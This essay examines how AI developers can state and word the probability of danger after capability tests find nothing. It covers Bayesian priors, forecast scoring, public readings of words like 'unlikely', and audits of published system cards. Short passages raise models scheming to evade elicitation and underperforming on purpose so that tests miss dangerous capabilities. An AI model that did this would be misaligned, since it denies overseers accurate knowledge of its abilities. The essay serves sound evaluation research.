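An evaluator can base the starting credence on the trend across earlier models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's protein-mutation test was 0.10 higher than the previous model's and 0.20 below the warning level. If increases between models follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the next model has about a 2 percent chance of reaching the warning level. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the chance is about 16 percent. An evaluator can't estimate the standard deviation from a single increase, so they need data from many models and similar tests.

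An evaluator can also get a probability from a risk model, which breaks a harm into steps and estimates the probability of each, as engineers began doing for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for AI. The first describes scenarios that lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe they are. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events that gives the probability of each event depending on what happened before it.

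These dependencies can change the answer a lot. Suppose an attack has three stages, and attackers succeed at each one 30 percent of the time on average. If the stages are independent, 2.7 percent of attacks succeed. Now suppose a third of attackers are skilled and succeed at each stage 90 percent of the time, while the rest always fail. The average for the first stage is still 30 percent, but 24 percent of attacks succeed, nine times as many.

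A network can represent this difference, but someone must still supply the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the method's main limitations. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on what the state of the art is, yet the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers asks companies to use "state of the art" methods.

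When experts supply the numbers, a structured procedure can at least make their reasoning easier to check. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was similar. Its 170 participants made their own forecasts on 59 questions about threats to humanity, then debated them in groups. Half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes.

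Even the best available forecasts may be poor. A good record on short-term questions doesn't show that someone can forecast rare catastrophes decades away. Forecasters can also be far off on questions about the next few months. In Active Site's laboratory trial, they expected about five times as many novices with AI models to succeed as actually did. One miss doesn't show that forecasters are badly calibrated, but it is a good reason to give a range and to check forecasts wherever possible.

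Barrett and colleagues also tried the Delphi method with AI models instead of people. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini played 40 kinds of expert and estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold. Their estimates for seven of the defeaters were between 62 and 73 percent. They gave 19 percent to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around the further training that testers use to bring out its abilities. Over ten repetitions of the process, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

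This makes the method repeatable, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

### Claiming only what the evidence supports

People who assess safety-critical software often can't justify a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Some use conservative Bayesian inference, in which they state only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, then find the worst result that any prior consistent with those parts would give.

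Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many more failure-free uses this caution can require. If the assessor initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 4,602 uses without a failure give a 99 percent probability that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor commits only to the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, the same claim can require 46,861 uses without a failure.

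The effect is even stronger in the invented test. Suppose the evaluator can justify only a 20 percent probability that the model's success rate is at least 5 percent. In the worst case, a dangerous model succeeds in exactly 5 percent of attempts and a harmless one in slightly fewer. The two would fail every attempt in a test about equally often, so the credence stays at 20 percent however many times the model fails.

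The earlier figure of 8 percent therefore depended heavily on the assumption that harmless models never succeed. Suppose the evaluator can also justify a 50 percent chance that the model can't do the task at all. If the test is certain to work, 20 attempts without a success then lower the worst-case credence to 10.6 percent, and 100 lower it to 0.24 percent. Evidence of complete inability, such as the model never getting past the first step, may be more useful than many extra attempts.

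Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, and that the result still depends on the statistical model.

Worst-case estimates are not calibrated probabilities, because if evaluators always reported them, danger would turn out to be rarer than the reports suggested. A worst-case figure is useful for deciding whether a release is acceptable, but readers also need the evaluator's best estimate.

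### How to score rare predictions

Evaluators may never learn whether a model was dangerous, but they can check some of the predictions that follow from the probability they state. If an evaluator gives a model a 2.6 percent chance of being dangerous, and a later, better test would detect the capability in 90 percent of dangerous models, the evaluator should expect about a 2.3 percent chance that the test detects it in this model. The evaluator can make such forecasts for many models and dangers, then compare them with the later results.

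Some of these forecasts would have odds closer to even, which would make them more informative. An evaluator could predict whether two more weeks of work on prompts and tools will raise a score past its warning level, or whether outside experts will succeed where the developer's staff failed. In their template, Goemans and colleagues mention a related idea called "prediction evals", which test whether someone can forecast how a result will carry over to new conditions.

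A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score. For a forecast with probability p, it is

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and on average forecasters do best by giving the probability they really believe. If an evaluator gives 50 events a 10 percent chance each and five happen, the average score is 0.09. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

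The Brier score is not very sensitive to small probabilities. If an event has a 1 percent chance, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent will score less than 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1 percent. A logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, penalizes overconfidence about rare events much more heavily.

Any scoring method needs many forecasts. Suppose events that an evaluator gives a 1 percent chance really happen 5 percent of the time. With 100 independent forecasts, a standard statistical test has about a 74 percent chance of catching the mistake. A developer may take many years to release 100 models, but it could make 100 forecasts about later tests much sooner.

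Barrett and colleagues checked their AI panel in this way on 100 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, but it gave less extreme probabilities. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30 percent of events happen, someone who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

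A more serious weakness of forecasting test results is that, if every test misses deliberate underperformance, an evaluator can correctly predict null results and earn an excellent score while the models are dangerous. Some of the questions therefore need answers from sources outside the developer's own tests, such as trials with human participants, discoveries by users and real incidents. Even then, a good record on ordinary questions makes an estimate of catastrophic risk more credible but doesn't confirm it.

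### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Many safety specialists distrust figures like these. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Several doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative evidence into a single number. Goemans and colleagues expressed the threshold in their template in words because a numerical one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

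The objection has some force. A figure of 2.6 percent looks like a measurement, and readers may forget that in the invented test it depends on two guesses, the starting credence and the doubt about the test.

But describing the probability in words still requires guessing. A developer that releases a model after calling danger "very unlikely" has judged the probability low enough to accept. If it also thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a delay, it is acting as if the probability were below about 1 percent. Stating that figure lets other people ask where it came from and later check it against events.

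*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection that estimates of AI risk lack the objective basis that engineers had when they warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*. It replies that those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk estimates are often imprecise and disputed, and when people have to choose, there is "no alternative to working with these rough materials".

That is a good argument for using rough numbers, but an evaluator still needs to show how rough they are, which they can do by giving a range and the assumptions behind it. Suppose that, in the invented test, reasonable people's starting credence in danger ranges from 5 to 50 percent, and their estimates of the chance that the test doesn't work range from 5 to 20 percent. After 100 clean attempts, their credence in danger would range from 0.3 to 17 percent.

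This wide range includes the 1 percent standard, so the decision depends on which assumptions are right. Running the same test another thousand times would barely narrow the range, so the evaluator should look for evidence about earlier models and about what the test can miss.

Decision-makers also need to understand those assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they show they can explain and challenge the safety argument, and that they record what they don't understand and whether it matters. An executive who can't say what would raise the estimate from 3 to 10 percent isn't in a good position to rely on it, whether it is stated as a number or in words.

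## How do readers take "no evidence", "unlikely" and "cannot rule out"?

Developers mostly describe the remaining danger from a model in words, and readers may understand those words quite differently from how the developer meant them. Psychologists have measured the size of such differences, mainly with statements about climate change, medicine and intelligence analysis.

### "No evidence"

"There is no evidence that the model is dangerous" is true whether nobody has looked or a search, weak or strong, found nothing. The evaluator in the invented test could write that sentence with a credence anywhere from 20 percent down to about 1 percent that the model is dangerous.

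In April 2020, some governments were considering letting people who had recovered from COVID-19 travel or return to work. The World Health Organization (WHO) caused alarm when its *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020) warned that there was "currently no evidence" that people with antibodies were protected against a second infection. There was no evidence because, as WHO explained in the same document, no study had yet tested whether antibodies give immunity.

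UN News (2020) repeated the warning in its first sentence. WHO also posted it on Twitter, then clarified that it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that would give "some level of protection". According to ClickOnDetroit (2020), WHO added that it did not yet know how strong the protection would be or how long it would last. WHO deleted the original tweet, but several news outlets had already cited it, as Soave (2020) reports in *WHO Deletes Misleading Tweet That Spread Paranoia About COVID-19 Reinfection*.

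WHO's sentence was accurate, and the lack of studies was a good reason not to issue immunity passports. But it left out what WHO expected, so people could take the lack of studies as a sign that they had no protection. In a report on an AI model, "no evidence" is more likely to reassure people too much, because a missing test can look like a sign of safety. A developer that has not tested for a capability can avoid this by writing "we did not test for this".

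### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which they gave a probability for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated these figures from the answers:

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80 percent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1% to 10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |
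| Could happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |

People disagreed most about "realistic possibility". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski points out that the official British definition is 40 to 50 percent, lower than the typical answer. The participants chose to take the quiz, and most lived in Britain or the United States, so the figures may not hold for other readers. But *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical research, also puts "unlikely" at 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 30.

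The range for "highly unlikely" is a serious problem for safety reports. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the probability of danger is below 1 percent, and then reports that danger is "highly unlikely". At least half of the people in the quiz would take this to mean 5 percent or more and think the developer had missed its standard. Another developer could use the same words for a probability of 15 percent, and many readers would consider that a normal use of the phrase.

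Kucharski did not ask about "cannot rule out", which literally means only that the probability is not zero or negligible. Teigen (2025), a psychologist, describes a classroom exercise that shows how little such wording can convey. He told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When he asked them to complete the sentence "it is possible to win...", 80 percent wrote $1,000. They then gave the same answer for "it is almost impossible to win...".

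One ticket has a 0.1 percent chance of winning that prize. A developer could truthfully write "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" when the chance of danger is about that low, but a reader who takes it to mean "it could happen" may think of 40 percent. The phrase can explain a precaution, but readers still need an estimate of the danger.

### Putting numbers beside the words

Some organisations define terms such as "unlikely" numerically. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms that way.

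They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered, and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also open a table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each term.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers in the sentence |
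|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, people hardly distinguished "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Adding the numbers helped, but the typical answer for "very unlikely" was still above 10 percent, and the share of answers outside the IPCC's ranges fell only from 53 to 41 percent. Three of the six sentences with these two terms contained double negatives, which might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

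*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that found the same pattern. In all 25 samples, which covered 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses, people took the IPCC's terms for likelihood to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than intended. Readers who made the same mistake with a report on an AI model would worry too much about a danger described as "very unlikely" and too little about one described as "very likely".

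Budescu recommended printing a range beside every term and changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misunderstand a phrase usually don't realize it.

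Where a report prints the numbers also matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability each term could mean. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, an answer of 1 to 15 percent has a 53 percent overlap with an official range of 5 to 20 percent, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

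| How people could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By opening a table | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the term | 40% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table did so. A developer that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

Professionals who worry about false precision can come to accept numerical probabilities. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added them to its forecasts from 2004 to 2011, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff disliked the practice at first but got used to it, and the head of the unit reported that it made them pay more attention to their judgements.

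### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but lead readers to think about opposite outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small possibility".

In one experiment, 481 people in Britain took "unlikely" to mean 24 percent on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean 19 percent. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. Of those who read "unlikely", 97 percent chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the distance to the river, compared with 20 percent of those who read "a small possibility". The "unlikely" group therefore focused more on the flood not happening, even though it gave the flood a slightly higher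 probability.

Readers also thought a projection had less scientific support when it used "unlikely". In another experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3°C. Those who read that this was "unlikely" thought 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with the projection, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Like "a small probability", the numerical range also focused readers' attention on the warming happening.

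The evidence that this changes people's decisions is more mixed. The four wordings in the 3°C experiment caused about the same level of concern, though the positive wording caused more concern in a later experiment with 873 people. In a computer game from earlier research, players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

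Positive wording can also make people too willing to recommend something. In an example from Juanchich (2024), 91 percent of people would recommend a medical treatment with "a possibility" of working, but only 58 percent would recommend one with "a 30-35% chance".

If the same holds for AI, "it is unlikely that the model can help build a weapon" will make readers think of reasons why it can't, and "there is a small chance that it can" will make them think of ways it might. The second wording is probably better for a severe harm, because decision-makers need to keep a low-probability catastrophe in mind. Giving the estimated probability as a number too would reduce the risk of overreaction.

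### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers may worry that readers will trust them less if they say how unsure they are. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five studies, varying the topic, the amount of uncertainty and how they described it. People noticed the uncertainty, and their trust in the numbers fell slightly when it was described explicitly in words. The researchers found little sign that numerical ranges reduced trust. When they used words such as "about" or "estimated", people did not notice the uncertainty.

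*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies that also compared a numerical range with a general statement that uncertainty exists. The general statement lowered trust in the information in both studies, and by more than the range did, but it lowered trust in the source in only one. The researchers therefore advise against replacing a known range with a general statement.

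Specific verbal caveats can also increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists who admitted the limits of their own study as more trustworthy and no less expert.

None of these studies involved a company describing the risks of its own product. Readers might respect a company for admitting weaknesses in its tests, or suspect that it is hiding something worse. The results still give developers a reason to write "between 1 and 10 percent" rather than "with substantial uncertainty" when they can justify a range.

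### Likelihood and confidence

A range shows how uncertain a probability is, but not why. Suppose two evaluators each put the chance of danger at 5 percent, one after a thorough and well-checked test and the other mostly by guessing. The second evaluator's figure could change a lot after one more test.

The IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. US intelligence analysts make the same distinction under a directive called ICD 203, basing confidence on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that the chance of an event is roughly even, as with a coin toss. To avoid confusing readers, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood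 in the same sentence.

The likelihood scales themselves differ:

| Position on the scale | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest term | "exceptionally unlikely", below 1% | "almost no chance", 1% to 5% |
| "Very unlikely" | below 10% | 5% to 20% |
| "Unlikely" | below 33% | 20% to 45% |
| Middle term | "about as likely as not", 33% to 66% | "roughly even chance", 45% to 55% |
| "Likely" | above 66% | 55% to 80% |
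| "Very likely" | above 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Highest term | "virtually certain", above 99% | "almost certain", 95% to 99% |

A probability of 15 percent is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale and "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. Neither scale is fine enough for the most severe dangers, because ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1 percent and the IPCC has only one. A 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe gets the same IPCC term as a 1 in 100,000 chance, although it is 500 times as likely.

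Even a defined likelihood can be ambiguous. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with Bayesian methods, which give a degree of belief, and others with frequentist methods, which describe how often a procedure would be wrong. Readers of AI reports could easily confuse the two as well, for example by taking a 95 percent confidence bound to mean a 5 percent chance of danger.

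The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a different solution, which applies directly to null results. It inspects countries for diversion of nuclear material to weapons and publishes its conclusions every year. For some countries, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use, because it found no indication of diversion. For others, it draws the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, which also requires finding no indication of undeclared material or activities.

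Iraq showed why the difference matters. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and reported no diversion, but those checks did not cover its secret weapons programme. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency can draw the broader conclusion only for countries where the protocol is in force. If it has not yet drawn that conclusion for such a country, it states that it is still evaluating whether there is undeclared material, so readers can see what the narrower conclusion leaves out.

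Both conclusions still depend on how likely the inspectors were to notice a violation. The published wording doesn't include that probability, but it does show how widely the agency looked. The scope is unclear in Anthropic's statement that it saw "no indication" that Claude Opus 5.5 can develop new hacking capabilities. On its own, the statement could cover only the tests the company ran, or it could be a judgement about everything the model might do.

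### Wording for AI reports

No published experiment seems to have tested how readers understand AI system cards, so applying these findings to them involves some guesswork. People who read system cards may know more about probability than the volunteers in these studies, but many people will see only a summary or a news report.

The closest work examines the texts but does not test readers. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) looks at OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an older model, which rated the model's persuasive abilities as "medium" risk although its voice mode scored low and its text mode only "marginally" crossed the threshold. Samadi argues that readers may repeat the label without the qualification. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) rewrites Anthropic's explanation of its safeguards for Opus 4 so that the decision and the uncertainty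 behind it appear together. Both suggestions are plausible, and a developer could easily test them on readers.

Anthropic's February rating for new biological and chemical weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", combines several things that the IPCC and ICD 203 keep separate. It could mean that the probability is low but the evidence is poor, or that the probability might not be low. "Risk" also covers both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so a reader can't tell which the company considers low.

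Vague descriptions of the harm make this worse. In the experiment by Budescu and colleagues, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The researchers suggest the vagueness of the first event may have affected the answers, though the two events also differ in other ways. Readers of an AI report may give different probabilities to "severe misalignment" because they imagine different events.

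We can compare the conventions by applying each one to the same result from the invented test. After 100 attempts with no sign of danger, and assuming a 10 percent chance that the test doesn't work, the estimated probability of danger was 2.6 percent. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 0.3 to 17 percent.

| Convention | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| IPCC | It is very unlikely (below 10%) that the model is dangerous. Confidence: low. |
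| ICD 203 | There is almost no chance (1% to 5%) that the model is dangerous. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have not checked what the test can detect. |
| IAEA, narrower conclusion | We found no indication of the capability in 100 attempts at this task. We are still evaluating whether other methods would reveal it. |
| Numbers with positive wording | There is about a 3 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Depending on the assumptions, it could be as low as 0.3 percent or as high as 17 percent. |

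The ICD 203 version is likely to reassure readers most, since people in the quiz typically took "almost no chance" to mean 2 percent. A reader who skips its second sentence will also miss the doubt. The narrower IAEA wording is the hardest to misread as a claim of safety, but it gives no probability. A developer could combine it with the numerical version, which leaves readers the least room to substitute their own number.

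## What should a report of no danger contain, and do published reports contain it?

"No successful attempts were observed" would be true of the invented test, but it would also be true if the evaluator had made two attempts or two thousand, or if the model had refused every task. Careful wording can't help readers if the report leaves out facts like these. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to check what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Readers need a fairly long list of details to do that for a null result.

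### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a developer should report about its benchmark tests for chemical and biological dangers. They revised the list with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on an item and a full point for giving more detail. The items fall into six categories:

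| Category | Examples of what the report must state | How a null result can mislead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | Who the attacker is, and which scores would rule the capability in or out | Readers can't tell whether a low score means anything |
| Test construction (9) | Number of tasks, how graders marked them, how often graders agreed | A faulty answer key can turn successes into failures |
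| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version, active safeguards, tools, time limits | Refusals or poor tools can look like inability |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs | An average can hide a dangerous best run |
| Baselines (5) | How well people did, who they were, how long they had | A score that looks low may match an expert's |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast | The developer might have drawn the same conclusion from any score |

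The item on ruling a capability out matters most for a null result. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on fixing laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. The questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a score below 60 percent is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so more tests are needed. For full credit, the developer must publish such score ranges and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

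Under a related item, the developer must state which results would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside party. Otherwise it can move the threshold after seeing the scores, perhaps without noticing.

The items on elicitation and performance show how much a score depends on the test conditions. In another invented example in the standard, a model scores 47.3 percent on average and 68.8 percent in its best run. With a better scaffold, higher limits on time and text, and the best of five answers to each question, the average rises to 63.7 percent. If the warning level were 60 percent, a developer that published only the 47.3 percent average would report a null result.

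A report also has to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get around them. Testing only a version without safeguards isn't always enough. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages some abilities. A developer that tests both versions can report the higher score.

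Grading can also hide an ability, for example when a grader rejects a correct answer because it uses different units. The standard therefore requires developers to state whether they checked an automated grader against human experts, and full credit requires a figure for how well the two agreed.

A score has to be compared with a baseline to be meaningful, but human performance is no longer a useful baseline on many tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models have passed human experts on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. A developer may then use another baseline if it explains why. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model is compared only with earlier models, every step can look small while capabilities grow to a dangerous level. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 is vulnerable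 to this problem.

The standard also requires a forecast of how much better the same model might perform in three to six months as people improve the prompts and tools. For a model with published weights, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. This comes close to stating how long a null result remains valid. Under two more items, the developer must report how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant.

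A high STREAM score shows only that a report is informative. A developer could run a useless test, describe it perfectly and get full marks, but readers could then see that the test was useless. The standard also doesn't fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming.

### Fields that a null result needs

STREAM covers benchmark scores in general, so some of its requirements are too weak for a score of zero. A report meets the minimum requirement on uncertainty if it gives a standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample to another. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A developer could therefore write "0 percent, plus or minus 0" and meet the requirement.

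Kaur's template has 22 fields and is meant for null results from red-teaming. One of them is an exact upper bound, which for the invented test is 14 percent. Others have no counterpart in STREAM:

| Field | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Trial unit: what counts as one attempt | One complete try at the task |
| Detection rate on a positive control | Not measured |
| False-alarm rate with an acceptable model | Assumed to be zero |
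| Likelihood ratio of the result | 0.36 |
| Prior odds of danger | 0.25 |
| How much worse a wrongful release is than a delay | Not stated |
| The strongest claim that the test supports | The success rate is below 14 percent |

The trial unit shows whether the developer counted single prompts or whole red-teaming campaigns, and the detection rate shows whether the test could have found the capability. The prior odds and the likelihood ratio let readers calculate the evaluator's credence. STREAM does not require reports to give this credence in any form. Readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own.

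In the field for the strongest supported claim, the developer must state only what its sample supports. Kaur gives the example of a model that produces no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. If an unacceptable model would cause harm in about 1 percent of its answers, the developer may claim that the result cuts the odds of danger tenfold. If the rate would be 1 in 10,000, the same result supports only an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the rate of harmful answers, and the developer should publish that bound instead of writing that it saw no harmful outputs.

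For the rarest harms, the template requires the developer to state that no benchmark of a practical size could settle the question, and to name the other evidence it relies on. Such a statement would be unusual in a system card, but it would stop people from treating a benchmark that found no danger as the main reason to feel safe.

Most of these fields take almost no work to fill in, because the developer already has the data. The exceptions are the detection and false-alarm rates, which take a lot of work to measure. A developer that hasn't measured them can still warn the reader by writing "not measured".

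### What published reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled disagreements in a meeting. They also sent their scores to the companies, which could object.

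| Report | Items at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 items in the comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one company, so each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what would have changed the conclusion. All three are important for a null result.

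The reports came out before STREAM, so the companies did not break any promise by missing its items. All three auditors helped write the standard, and other people might have chosen a different list. But the auditors' case studies show that the gaps changed what readers could learn.

The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one test, so that comparison favours the model. Even so, a reader who saw only the original chart would not have learned that the model was near expert level.

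The format of a virology test may have hidden a difference between OpenAI's o3 and the older o1. OpenAI asked for one correct answer to each question and reported that both models scored 59 percent. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Both models may have already reached the highest score that the easier format allowed in practice.

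Kaur checked nine public documents from AI developers for exact counts of harmful results and trials. Only one result came with both counts, and none of the documents reported how strongly the results depended on each other. Kaur calls this review preliminary, but readers need the missing numbers to calculate even the simplest upper bound.

### Does the report explain why the result is reassuring?

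A report can include all the test results without explaining why they imply safety. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti (2024) examined OpenAI's claim that o1-preview, a model from September 2024, could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills a novice would need to make a weapon. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argues that such tests support the claim only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them.

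| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Weakness as evidence of inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 81% | about 79%, with internet search | The model did as well as the experts |
| Little-known practical details | 69.1% (unfinished version) | not reported | Readers can't tell whether the model failed |
| Planning how to copy and join DNA | 39.4% (unfinished version) | 60% | The model did worse, but the test may be harder than helping a novice |

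None of the three tests meets both conditions. That doesn't show that o1-preview was dangerous, and Righetti says only that he can't tell from the tests. He could make this criticism because OpenAI had published more than most companies, and he credits it for that. A developer that publishes little is harder to criticise, so a lack of known flaws doesn't necessarily indicate quality.

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman reached a similar conclusion about several companies in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four tests, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model couldn't already provide that help. Google DeepMind didn't say whether it thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was less capable than an expert,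 or safe even if it was more capable.

A developer can also change its standards from one report to the next without saying so. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one set of biology tests a valid way to rule out the capability, because its models had become too advanced for the tests. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic used the tests again in the Claude 4 report without mentioning this, and said only that the models were below the threshold. Someone who read only that report would have thought this was a valid negative result.

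Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why. Google DeepMind changed a score on its own test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by letting the model make several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

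Some developers have since reported more, as OpenAI did on refusals and warning levels in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's CB-2 threshold still has no score attached.

A report can also give a probability, as Anthropic did years ago for Claude 3. The model did not reach any of Anthropic's warning levels for chemical and biological weapons, but Righetti notes that Anthropic gave a 30 percent chance that it would reach at least one of them within three months, as people found better ways to use it. That estimate gives readers more information about how long the result will last than most of the reports in these reviews do.

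### Reasons to leave things out

Leaving some details out of a report protects the public. A full example question about a dangerous pathogen, with a good answer, could help someone misuse the pathogen. Details of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help attackers do the same. Developers also worry that published test questions will end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well without having the skill being tested.

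Companies also omit information that may be valuable to competitors, such as their methods for improving a model's performance. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Time pressure leads to omissions too, since companies often finish these reports just before a release.

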